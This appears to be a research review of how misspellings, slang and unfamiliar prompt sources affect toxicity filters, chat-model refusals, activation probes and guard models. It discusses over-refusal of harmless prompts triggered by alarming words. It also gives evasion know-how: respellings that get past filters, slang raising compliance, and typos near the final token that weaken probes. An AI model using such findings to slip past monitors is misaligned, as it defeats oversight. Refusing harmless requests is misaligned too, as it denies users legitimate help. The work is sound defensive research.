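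Developers may have fixed the published failures, or the examples may have entered the training data. Selection could also explain much of the recovery, because researchers publish examples that fool a classifier, so the old version scores close to zero on them by design. Almost any retraining will change some of those wrong decisions, which corrects them. The new version could therefore make just as many mistakes as the old one on fresh respellings and still score much higher on the published ones.

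The same problem will affect *NoisyHate*, since developers have been able to train on its sentences for several years. Ye, Le and Lee (2025) describe a later version of the dataset in *NoisyHate*, adding baseline results for restoring standard spelling and for understanding respelt text. They report that human-written respellings differ in character from those in earlier algorithm-generated datasets. This difference supports collecting real respellings, but it doesn't on its own show that synthetic tests predict badly, because systems can still rank in the same order on both kinds of text.

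The results for Perspective will soon be only of historical interest. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with migration. After that date, researchers won't be able to test Perspective on new respellings or rerun the old sentences with harmless ones added.

Perspective's results are also a poor guide to the systems that websites might use instead. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems on the same content: Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and the general-purpose models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The systems often disagreed about what counts as hate speech. If two systems disagree about a comment before anyone respells it, they have probably placed it on different sides of their thresholds or at different distances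 from them, so the same respelling could change one decision but not the other. Newer models have since replaced most of the seven, so it is even riskier to assume that today's systems would lose the 14 points that Perspective did.

### Respelling in live conversation

Chat on Roblox, a gaming platform with many underage users, contains respellings typed by users rather than inserted by a program. Roblox's automated filter checks messages before they appear and replaces blocked text with hash marks. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), Kaushik, Brown and colleagues recorded the chat window on public servers for four games in 2024 and 2025, then transcribed the video with text-recognition software. They collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked all or part of 88,273 messages, or 4.3%.

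To see how people respond to filtering, the researchers examined 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages the filter had already masked. Some users respelled a blocked word and sent it again. Others reworded the message or split it into parts. Some tried one version after another, using the filter's response to decide what to write next.

Tests like *NoisyHate* use a fixed set of respellings, so they don't measure how users adapt to a filter. On Roblox, the filter helps determine which respellings people write. If Roblox trained its filter to recognise the current ones, users would probably invent others, and a benchmark of last year's messages would show an improvement that moderators might never see. A random typo generator has the same limitation, since its output doesn't change in response to the filter either.

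The study can't show how often respelling gets profanity past the filter, because the researchers saw the chat only after moderation. Most of their examples of profanity that got through contain altered spellings, abbreviations or substitute words. This could be because the filter catches standard spellings and misses altered ones, or because nearly all the profanity users typed was altered and the filter caught most of it. Telling which is true would require the words behind the hash marks, which only Roblox has.

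Even the number of respellings in the collection is uncertain. The software sometimes introduced errors, as in "easv nass", which was probably "easy pass". The researchers also removed messages that were more than 85% similar to another, to avoid counting duplicates. If a user resends a 20-character message with one letter changed, the two versions are 95% similar, so this step could have deleted some of the retries that matter most for studying respelling. Many of the remaining misspellings are ordinary mistakes by children still learning to spell, rather than attempts to avoid the filter.

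## Do misspellings and slang change what chat models refuse?

Misspellings and slang do change what chat models refuse, but the changes are often small, and they make some models refuse more and others refuse less. The effect of misspellings on a model also poorly predicts the effect of slang. Nearly all of this evidence comes from synthetic rewrites of harmful requests. Few studies test harmless requests, and fewer still test messages that people wrote for their own purposes.

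### How SORRY-Bench makes and judges its slang

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 requests that a developer might want a model to refuse, ten in each of 44 categories. Each is a grammatical command, such as "Provide ways to underreport your income on your tax return." The researchers showed GPT-4 a few examples of each of six writing styles, including misspellings, slang and "uncommon dialects", and had it rewrite every request in each style. They also applied persuasion techniques, ciphers and translations, which brought the total to 20 altered versions of the benchmark, or 8,800 extra prompts.

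The slang is synthetic because GPT-4 wrote it to imitate how people talk, although the paper presents its rewrites as variations that real users might apply. It could be heavier, more dated or more uniform than what users type. GPT-4 also wrote the misspellings, so they don't follow the letter-swapping rules of an ordinary typo generator.

A second model classifies each reply as compliance or refusal. A reply counts as compliance if it contains substantial help with the request, even after an apology or a warning. Everything else, including nonsense, counts as a refusal. This model is a version of Mistral 7B that Xie and colleagues trained on 2,640 hand-labelled replies. On other labelled replies, it correctly classified 93.4% of the compliant replies and 91.1% of the refusals.

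The judge compares each reply with the original request, not the rewritten one. This guards against the error that caused most of the apparent failures in Moshood and colleagues' test. If GPT-4 accidentally removes the harm from a request and the model answers the harmless version, the judge should record a refusal because the answer doesn't fulfil the original request. But the same rule also counts misunderstandings as refusals, so a model that can't follow slang will look safe, as Maddula's small models did when they misread digits and emojis.

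### Does the change under misspelling predict the change under slang?

Xie and colleagues ran the rewritten requests on eight models. The table shows the share of plain requests that each model complied with, and how many percentage points that share changed for each style.

| Model | Plain requests | Misspellings | Slang | Dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +5 | +12 | +14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 0 | +3 | +6 |
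| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +8 | +5 | +3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +1 | +9 | +10 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | +12 | −4 | −4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | +2 | −11 | 0 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | +1 | 0 | +12 |

Misspellings raised compliance by 3.4 points on average and slang by 1.3. The slang average combines much larger changes in opposite directions, from 12 points more compliance for GPT-4o to 11 points less for Mistral. Gemma complied more often with misspelt requests than with plain ones, but less often with slang.

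These rounded figures give a correlation of 0.05 between the change under misspellings and the change under slang. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.68 to 0.73, so eight models are too few to rule out a strong relationship in either direction. Excluding one model, Gemma, raises the correlation to 0.41.

Chance could be weakening the correlation. Xie and colleagues took only one reply per prompt, and the wording of each reply was partly random. If 10% of the 440 decisions change for any reason, the standard error of the net change is 1.5 points. Five of the eight changes under misspelling are no larger than 2 points, so they could easily be noise.

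Models' responses to slang predict their responses to dialect better than their responses to misspellings do, with a correlation of 0.75 and an interval from 0.10 to 0.95. This is plausible because slang and dialect mostly replace words, while misspellings only alter them. But GPT-4 wrote both the slang and the dialect versions, so the models could also be reacting to patterns in its writing.

Comparing compliance rates instead of changes in compliance makes the misspelling test look much more predictive than it is. Compliance with misspelt requests correlates with compliance with slang at 0.89, but compliance with plain requests correlates with it at 0.93. The misspelling test adds nothing here because it mostly measures how compliant each model already was. Raw accuracy on corrupted photographs was misleading for the same reason.

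### What the 2026 audit adds

These eight models are now old. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) applied the same 20 styles to 17 systems. Nine were separate models, and the other eight were four sizes of Qwen3, each with reasoning mode on and off. GPT-5.5 complied with 17.0% of the plain requests and 26.1% of the slang ones.

Slang was the worst of the 20 styles for GPT-5.5, and selecting the worst style exaggerates the effect. Still, chance alone is unlikely to produce a nine-point gap, because the standard error would be only 2.5 points even if 120 of the 440 decisions had changed. For each of the other eight separate models, the worst style was a persuasion technique.

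The audit reports the rate for each system's worst style and, for eight of the 17 systems, an average over the six writing styles. It gives no separate rate for misspellings, so we can't use its tables to repeat the comparison above on the newer systems, but the averages allow a rougher check. GPT-5.5 averaged 19.3% over the six styles, so the five other than slang must average about 17.9%, less than a point above the rate for plain requests. A developer who tested only those five styles, which include misspellings, and looked at the average would have had almost no warning about slang.

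Averaging compliance over all 20 styles would have been worse, because the 13.4% average makes GPT-5.5 look safer on rewritten requests than on plain ones. The average is low because GPT-5.5 rarely complied with requests in cipher (4.7%) or translation (9.8%). Latif and colleagues warn that low compliance with cipher requests may only mean that the model couldn't decode them.

The compliance rates depend heavily on what counts as harmful. Fifty of SORRY-Bench's requests are for medical, financial, legal or similar advice, including one for help drafting a lease. A model that answered only those 50 would have a compliance rate of 11.4%. Latif and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 label GPT-5.5's answers to the plain requests as safe or unsafe. It labeled 3.4% unsafe, while SORRY-Bench's own judge counted 17.0% as compliance. The effect of slang could also be larger or smaller under a different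 judge.

In the test that Haiku judged, OpenAI's systems, separately from GPT-5.5 itself, blocked 37 of the 440 plain requests, and another 54 got empty responses. Slang could therefore raise compliance by getting a request past a filter, without changing how the model responds. A company that only wants to know how the whole service behaves can ignore this distinction, but engineers need it to know which part to fix.

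### Flips in both directions

Overall compliance can again change little even when many individual responses flip between compliance and refusal. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) tested several open-source models on harmful queries with typos and paraphrases. They found flips in both directions, with some edits turning an unsafe response into a refusal. Maddula's emoji rewrites also had effects in both directions. David and colleagues found 27 refusal flips in 294 pairs of prompts.

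Those 27 flips are about 9% of the pairs. Larsen found a range of 5–12% for identical prompts run five times at temperature zero, so typos may have caused only some of the flips.

Repeating a test can reverse a ranking. Latif and colleagues ran several versions of VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, twice on the same 200 harmful prompts, with random sampling turned off. A version with extra safety training gave unsafe responses 3 points more often than the original in the first run and 5.5 points less often in the second. Tiny numerical differences probably changed a word partway through many responses, and the text diverged from there.

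Latif and colleagues then generated eight responses to each prompt, this time with random sampling, and the two versions differed by only 0.2 points. SORRY-Bench has more prompts, which should reduce chance differences, but many of the changes in the eight-model table are smaller than those that arose by chance in this experiment.

### When models refuse harmless requests

SORRY-Bench contains only unsafe requests, so neither it nor the audit can show whether slang makes a model worse at recognising harm or just more willing to answer. Latif and colleagues also tested some of their models on 32 harmless prompts, but they counted refusals as safe, so they couldn't detect wrongful ones.

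*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) studies wrongful refusals directly. The researchers took 2,000 prompts from collections of harmless requests that look risky, generated five rewrites of each, and gave the roughly 10,700 prompts left after filtering to nine models. The rewrites change the wording, the formality, or how alarming the key words sound, but not the spelling.

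Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, refused about 60% of these harmless prompts. The other seven models refused between 1.9% and 8.2%. These rates are approximate because the researchers detected refusals by searching for expressions such as "sorry" and "can't", which also appear in helpful answers. The researchers also wrapped each prompt in a safety instruction, which may have made the models more cautious.

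Anonto and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's refusals were consistent as well as how common they were. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the same model had answered. They then scored each pair by how differently the model processed the two prompts:

confusion score = 0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Token drift is the difference between the model's internal representations of the words. Probability shift is the difference in the probability the model assigned to each word, and perplexity contrast is the difference in how predictable each whole prompt was to the model. The researchers averaged the score over the five pairs and called a refusal severely confused if the average reached 0.75.

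| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Average confusion score | Severely confused refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused the same share of prompts, but Mistral had a hundred times as many severely confused refusals. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often while one is far less stable. That may well be true, but most of this gap comes from setting the threshold for severe confusion at 0.75. The models' average scores differ by only about 10%, and Mistral's is much closer to the threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.70 would have made the severely confused share about 83% for Mistral and 19% for Qwen.

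The score also may not measure inconsistency. It rises when a model processes a refused prompt differently from its answered neighbours, which could just as well mean that the prompts themselves are less alike. A more direct measure would be the share of the 2,000 groups in which a model answered some versions of a request and refused others.

In the study, riskier-sounding wording may have triggered some wrongful refusals. Among close rewrites that used mostly different words, Mistral 7B refused 9.8% of the riskier-sounding ones and 6.4% of the safer-sounding ones. But those percentages represent only about 18 and 11 refusals, so a more controlled experiment is needed to show whether the wording itself causes the difference.

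### How much can one word change?

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They started with harmless prompts that each model refused, then replaced one key word with a milder synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word instead changed refusals by at most 2 points.

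The second result is a control. Prompts chosen because a model refused them will tend to get fewer refusals on a second attempt, even if the wording stays the same. If that explained the drop, replacing an unimportant word would have produced it too.

Adding a word can instead increase refusals. When Zhang and colleagues added an irrelevant harm-related word to the end of prompts that all eight models had answered, refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. One of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, could often pick out the added word when asked in a separate chat. Even on prompts where it nearly always could, the word raised refusals by 33 points.

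To find out which words have this effect, the researchers read each model's activations just before it began its reply. They added 24 harm-related words and 24 neutral words of similar length to the same 96 prompts. They took the average difference between the two sets of activations as a direction, and most of the harm-related words pushed the activations the same way along it. The models refused more when the researchers artificially pushed the activations along this direction, and less when they pushed them the opposite way.

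Zhang and colleagues then ranked words by how far each one pushed a model toward refusal. For Qwen3.5-4B they ranked 71,583 words, with sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes near the top. They checked the ranking for each model by adding 40 words to prompts they hadn't used to build it. The rank correlation between a word's position and its effect on refusals ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

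They didn't test misspellings, but their results suggest that a typo will matter much more in some words than in others. If misspelling the key word of a ten-word prompt changes the refusal rate by 28 points, and misspelling any other word has no effect, a test with one random typo per prompt will show an average change of only 2.8 points. Aggarwal and Zesch found a similar problem with toxicity classifiers.

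Unlike typos, slang replaces words with different ones, which might trigger a refusal. For example, "How do I kill it at my job interview?" is harmless but contains the word "kill." A typo generator will rarely turn an ordinary word into a trigger word, so a typo test is likely to miss this sort of false alarm. This could be one reason why the effects of misspellings and slang were so weakly related in SORRY-Bench.

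The trigger words also vary between models. The other seven models' rankings of these words correlated with Qwen3.5-4B's at 0.36 to 0.76, so the same typo could change a word that is important for one model but unimportant for another. A ranking of models by robustness could thus depend on the prompts in the test, even with the same typo generator and error rate.

Zhang and colleagues found that replacing trigger words with milder synonyms made models answer more harmful prompts, but also more harmless ones. If typos in trigger words have the same effect, a test with only harmful prompts will measure the loss of safety but not the increase in answers to legitimate users.

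### Refusals of messages that people really wrote

Computer security questions are a good place to look for wrongful refusals in natural text, because legitimate ones often contain words such as "exploit". *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that such words made refusals more common.

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, found 14,727 English prompts about security and privacy in WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They read 450 of these, 50 from each of nine topics. About 53 asked for help with protection, and 31 asked for help with attacks or other harmful acts. The collection therefore contains both requests that a model should answer and requests that it should probably refuse, in users' own words.

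Kim and colleagues then gave five current models 270 of the prompts that asked for advice, ten times each. They wanted to measure the quality and consistency of the answers, not refusals. For each prompt they made a checklist of what a good answer should cover, and three models scored the answers against it. GPT-5.5's answers were at least good enough on 98% of prompts, and Llama 4's on 47%.

A refusal would score badly on such a checklist, but so would a vague or mistaken answer, so we can infer little from Llama 4's result about how often it refused. GPT-5.5's result, however, means that it can't have consistently refused more than five or six of the 270 prompts (about 2%). That is reassuring about wrongful refusals of ordinary security questions.

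The study is less reassuring about rougher messages because the researchers excluded conversations that WildChat had flagged as toxic and prompts that began with known attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Those filters make sense in a study of advice, but they probably removed many of the crude or borderline messages where refusal mistakes are most likely.

None of these studies takes prompts that people misspelt, corrects the spelling, and compares a model's refusals of the two versions. Kim and colleagues' collection could supply pairs of misspelt and corrected prompts. If 9% of its prompts contain a spelling error, the rate found in chatbot queries on WhatsApp, the collection would yield about 1,300 pairs, three times the number of plain requests in SORRY-Bench.

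## Does a typo test show how prompt classifiers will do on prompts from new sources?

A typo test mostly doesn't show how prompt classifiers will do on prompts from new sources. David and colleagues tested the same probes on prompts with typos and on unfamiliar datasets. Typos lowered their simplest probe's detection by 12 percentage points, while new datasets lowered it by more than 40 by any reasonable count. The typos mainly made the probe miss harmful prompts. Some new datasets did the same, but others made it flag nearly every harmless prompt.

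The probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Their training data was 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. About a third of the prompts are harmful, including scams, direct requests for harm, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) and prompt injections (instructions planted to hijack a model). The rest are harmless, such as coding questions, customer-support messages and emails.

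### Why a small typo can disturb a probe

The simplest probe reads the activations at a single token, the marker that ends the user's message. These activations are a list of 4,096 numbers, x, and the probe multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

A typo barely changes the length of the vector x but does change its direction. When David and colleagues replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, the activation at the misspelt token turned by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer. By comparison, the final activations of two different prompts are about 35° apart. David and colleagues measured only typos that leave the word's number of tokens unchanged, so the effect of splitting a word into more tokens is unknown.

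An arrow of length R that turns by an angle θ moves its tip by

distance = 2R · sin(θ/2)

A turn of 50° moves the tip by 0.85R, and a turn of 5° moves it by 0.09R. The probe's score can change by at most this distance times the length of w, so the largest possible change is about ten times greater for the 50° turn.

The disturbance from a typo falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so a typo matters much more if it comes just before the token that the probe reads. A keyboard typo ten tokens from the end rotated the final activation by 4.7°. Replacing the final question mark rotated it by 7.9° when the replacement was a full stop and by 26.4° when it was a slash.

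This explains why a few typos can hurt detection more than many. David and colleagues' light test makes about three edits per message, most of them near the end, such as a typo in the last word or a change to the final punctuation. It cut the probe's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. Their heavy test puts a typo in every second word but lowered the same probe's rate by only 6.9 points.

To predict how much worse this probe will do on real messages, a developer therefore needs to know where users make errors as well as how often. People often leave off a final question mark, which could change the probe's output, but most typos in a long message are far from the end.

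### Three repairs

One way to make a classifier less sensitive to typos is to have it read more of the message. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this at Google DeepMind, whose probes now screen prompts to the Gemini chatbot for cyberattacks. David and colleagues tested three such designs that read every token, and each lost at most half a point on the light typos. A more powerful classifier that still read only the last token lost 12.5 points, so the improvement came from reading more tokens.

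Another repair is to train on typos. This raised the last-token probe's detection rate on the light test from 85.4% to 93.8%. The training used the same kinds of edits as the test, so it might help less with other kinds of typos.

The most effective repair for the last-token probe relies on the fact that the disturbance from a typo fades over the tokens that follow it. The system adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, runs the probe at the end of that text, and then discards the text so that it can't affect the chatbot's reply. This puts at least about 30 tokens between any typo in the message and the point where the probe is read. With this change, the probe caught 99.3% of harmful prompts without typos and 98.7% with them.

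### The typos that hurt the probe barely changed refusals

David and colleagues found 27 refusal flips in three small chat models, of which 12 were from answering to refusing and 15 were from refusing to answering. Flips were most common in the heavy test, at 20% of prompts for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen. These rates come to about 22 flips, more than the total for either direction, so they must include both. That leaves about five flips for the light test.

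Light typos did more damage to the last-token probe, and heavy typos did more damage to the chat models' refusals. A developer who ran only the light test on her chat model would therefore have little reason to suspect the probe. The refusal results are less certain because they come from only 49 harmful prompts per model.

### The same probes on unfamiliar datasets

In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the researcher trains a probe on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Seven of the 29 datasets contain both harmful and harmless prompts, which AUC requires. Without typos, average AUC on these seven ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 across the five probe designs. The last-token probe's average detection rate was 38.9%.

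The probe's average detection rate on the seven new datasets was 38.9%, which is 58.5 points below its 97.4% on familiar datasets, but this comparison exaggerates the loss. The 97.4% covers prompts from all 29 datasets, while the 38.9% is a simple average over seven, including two that the probe missed almost entirely. One of those two, AgentDojo, has only about 50 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-alarm rate amounts to half a prompt. Without those two datasets, the average rises to 53.8%, still about 44 points below the familiar result.

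In another respect, the test is too easy. David and colleagues reset the threshold on each new dataset so that the probe flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in it. A developer can't do this for a new source without labelled prompts from it.

Adding the light typos to the seven unfamiliar datasets lowered detection by only 3.5 points on average. The probe's detection rate on these datasets was already lower without typos, so the small drop doesn't mean that typos are less harmful there.

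| Unfamiliar dataset | Detection, clean | Detection, light typos |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | 93.5% | 85.4% |
| Jailbreak Classification | 82.4% | 71.2% |
| Jayavibhav | 44.8% | 43.6% |
| Deepset | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Qualifire | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| BIPIA | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| AgentDojo | 0.5% | 0.1% |

On the two datasets where the probe worked well, typos lowered its performance by 8 to 11 points, close to the 12-point drop on familiar data. A typo test therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how much typos hurt a probe that already works on a source, but it doesn't show that the probe will miss 85% or more of the harmful prompts from three of the seven datasets.

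The added text nearly eliminated the typo loss on familiar data but not on the unfamiliar datasets, where the probe lost 4.5 points to typos with the added text and 3.5 without it. The added text still made the probe better overall, because it raised detection of prompts without typos from 38.9% to 47.2%.

Even that gain depends on the wording of the added text. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested several wordings on nine unfamiliar datasets of harmful prompts. Without added text, the last-token probe for Llama caught an average of 31% of the harmful prompts, ranging from 4.9% to 77.7% across the datasets. A neutral request to read the message carefully lowered the average to 22%, while an instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign raised it to 51%. For the newer Gemma 4, the neutral request helped.

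A typo test is also a poor guide to whether a probe will miss harmful prompts or flag harmless ones on a new source. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, all five of David and colleagues' probe designs flagged as harmful at least 97% of APIGen-MT, a set of harmless conversations in which a model uses software tools. At the same threshold, the last-token probe missed 57% of HarmBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. A developer who had seen only the typo results would have expected the probes to miss harm in both cases.

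### What can five probe designs show about rankings?

The table compares the five designs on each test. Typo losses are percentage-point drops in the detection rate at 1% false alarms on familiar data. The last two columns are averages over the seven unfamiliar datasets without typos.

| Probe design | Loss, light typos | Loss, heavy typos | AUC, new datasets | Detection, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
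| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 | 0.814 | 38.9% |
| Average of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.863 | 44.3% |
| MLP, average over all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 | 0.844 | 40.6% |
| Attention, weighted average | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.918 | 46.3% |
| MultiMax, highest-scoring tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.879 | 44.3% |

The MLP design puts each token through a small neural network and averages the results. It lost the least performance to light typos and the most to heavy ones. Averaging over the whole message dilutes the effect of a single disturbed token, but not of disturbances throughout the message. Across all five designs, the rankings by light and heavy typos are unrelated (ρ = −0.05), so a developer who ran only one typo test couldn't predict how the designs would rank on the other.

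The five designs rank almost the same under heavy typos as they do by AUC on new datasets (ρ = 0.9). For light typos, ρ is only 0.36. All five do very well on familiar data, so differences in clean accuracy, which effective robustness corrects for, are unlikely to explain the match under heavy typos.

Still, the match is weak evidence that the heavy typo test predicts success on new datasets. Two unrelated rankings of five items reach a ρ of 0.9 or more one time in 24, and using two typo tests and several measures of success on new datasets gives many chances for a coincidence. David and colleagues also calculated AUC after pooling the scores from all seven datasets, which penalises designs whose scores drift between datasets. With that measure, ρ falls to 0.6 for heavy typos and becomes −0.36 for light typos. The designs are also not independent, since attention and MultiMax differ mainly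 in how they combine the same kind of token scores.

Later results make the match look even less reliable. David and Fomin tested four token-pooling designs on unfamiliar datasets, using two layers from each of three models. Without added text, attention came first in three of the six comparisons and last in two. For Llama, at the same layer as in the earlier study, MLP came first. The best and worst designs never differed by more than 2.8 points of AUC, so small changes in the data can change their ranking.

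Rankings also change from one dataset to the next. When the unfamiliar dataset was InjecAgent, a set of harmful instructions hidden in the output of software tools, the last-token probe caught all 1,020 prompts and MultiMax caught 6.6%. On most other sets of harmful prompts, MultiMax did at least as well as the last-token probe. These results show that a typo test can mislead a developer, but five designs are too few to establish that the test is a useful guide.

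### Probes learn where a prompt came from

Typos leave most of a prompt unchanged, including its length, layout and topic. These features often reveal which dataset the prompt came from, and a probe can use them as a shortcut. For example, every prompt in Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a password, has the same system prompt, an instruction to guard the password. A probe that learned to recognise this system prompt would flag every Mosscap prompt, with or without typos in the user's message, even if it hadn't learned to recognise attacks.

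A classifier can do well in an ordinary test by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from, because the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates results by training probes on 18 datasets, eleven of which are entirely harmful or entirely harmless. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 in an ordinary test and 0.912 in a leave-one-dataset-out test, where the test prompts come from a dataset excluded from training. For three other models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

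Datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts have the same problem. On Jayavibhav, where half the prompts are harmful, the probe classified 94.5% of new prompts correctly when it had trained on other prompts from that dataset, and 69.1% when it had not.

To check that activations reveal a prompt's source, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. It reached 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into parts that are easier to interpret.

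He then looked for features that help the probe only because of a particular dataset. For each feature j, he compared its weight in the full probe, w, with its weight after removing each dataset i:

retention = the smallest value of (weight without dataset i) / (weight with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 10 in the full probe and 0.3 after one dataset is removed. Its retention is at most 0.03, so nearly all of its value to the probe came from that dataset. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this definition, 28% of Llama's 50 most important features were shortcuts, as were 44% of Gemma's. The definition is somewhat arbitrary, and Llama's share would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

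This doesn't prove that shortcuts cause the gap. When Fomin removed the ones he had found, the probe's AUC on unfamiliar datasets fell by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the same information. He also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, and none closed the gap. Removing the 16 activation directions that best identify datasets made the probe slightly worse. Information about source and harm seems to overlap, which would make it hard to remove one without losing some of the other.

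In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, as in "How to make a bread". Their probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts to remove phrasing typical of the harmful datasets, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them.

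The probes in that experiment were trained on only one harmful and one harmless dataset, so they were more likely to rely on phrasing than probes trained on 28 datasets. But the experiment shows that a typo test, which changes only the spelling, doesn't test for the changes in phrasing that a new source may bring.

### Guard models that read the text

A guard model that reads the prompt instead of another model's activations can also do well on one source and badly on another. Fomin ran four such models on his datasets and compared them with his probe, which he tested only on unfamiliar datasets. The table shows the share of each kind of attack that each system caught. Indirect injections are instructions hidden in material the chatbot processes, such as an email.

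| System | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100% | 4.2% |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Fomin's probe | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% | 3.0% |

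Llama Guard is the best choice for harmful requests among the systems with few false alarms, and the worst for password extraction. This is partly because developers built these models for different jobs. Llama Guard mainly detects harmful content, while ProtectAI's model detects prompt injections. A typo test that used only harmful requests would not show the differences in the other columns. The guard models may also have trained on some of these datasets, so their results could be better than on sources they had not seen.

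The type of attack explains only part of the variation. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harm, but Fomin's probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench.

*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) offers a small comparison of how Polish-language guard models handle typos and text from a new source. The researchers labelled 900 texts as safe or unsafe and made a second version of each with 1 to 20 random changes. These included keyboard typos, text-recognition errors, and the replacement of all accented Polish letters with plain ones. The changes affected 8.1% of the characters on average. The researchers also tested some of the models on WildGuard, an English safety dataset that they machine-translated into Polish.

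The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, for four guard models that were not trained on the researchers' translated WildGuard data.

| Guard model | PL-Guard, clean | PL-Guard, typos | WildGuard in Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT | 0.927 | 0.913 | 0.678 |
| Llama Guard 3, original | 0.840 | 0.753 | 0.784 |
| Llama Guard 3, retrained on PL-Guard | 0.889 | 0.782 | 0.794 |
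| Llama-PLLuM 8B | 0.815 | 0.721 | 0.395 |

HerBERT, a small Polish model, had the smallest drop in score on the typo test (0.014), but it scored 0.249 lower on WildGuard than on clean PL-Guard text. The retrained Llama Guard had the largest drop from typos but the highest score on WildGuard. The models' rankings by drop in score on the two tests were uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but four models, two of them versions of Llama Guard, are too few to rule out a relationship. WildGuard may also be harder or have different labelling standards, so the drop on it may not be entirely due to unfamiliar prompts.

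When the researchers added translated training data from WildGuard and a related dataset, HerBERT's WildGuard score rose from 0.678 to 0.828, but the amount it lost to typos also grew, from 0.014 to 0.056. A developer who used the typo test to choose the training data would have rejected the version that did much better on WildGuard. WildGuard was no longer a new source for that version, but a developer would want to train a model on a source before using it there.

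A guard model can also seem robust because it flags everything. With one example of each hazard in its instructions, GPT-4.1-nano had an F1 score of 0.437 on clean text and 0.460 on text with typos. A model that called every text unsafe would score 0.438. The larger GPT-4.1, without examples, fell from 0.812 to 0.559, the kind of loss a typo test is meant to find. But F1 alone doesn't show whether the model missed more harmful text or raised more false alarms.

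### How much of this text did real users write?

Many of the datasets in these tests contain prompts that researchers wrote or programs assembled. BIPIA, for example, inserts attack instructions into emails, code and tables. The prompts in LLMail come from contestants trying to beat a defence, and language models generated those in PL-Guard. Fomin warns that if such datasets don't resemble the traffic a system receives, a leave-one-dataset-out test could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

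The Enron dataset is an exception because it consists of work emails by the company's employees. When David and colleagues left it out of training, their five designs flagged between 13% and 35% of the emails as harmful. One likely reason is that many of the emails left in the training data were attacks from LLMail and BIPIA. The attention design, which was hurt least by heavy typos and had the best average AUC on new datasets, raised the most false alarms. Although emails aren't prompts, a chatbot that helps with someone's inbox has to read them.

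Google's tests come closer to real use. Kramár and colleagues trained probes partly on user traffic from one Google product, with personal data removed, and tested them partly on traffic from another. Their attention probe flagged only 0.3% of the harmless short prompts at a threshold they chose mainly to avoid false alarms. This suggests that changing the source of prompts need not cause many false alarms if the training data includes real traffic.

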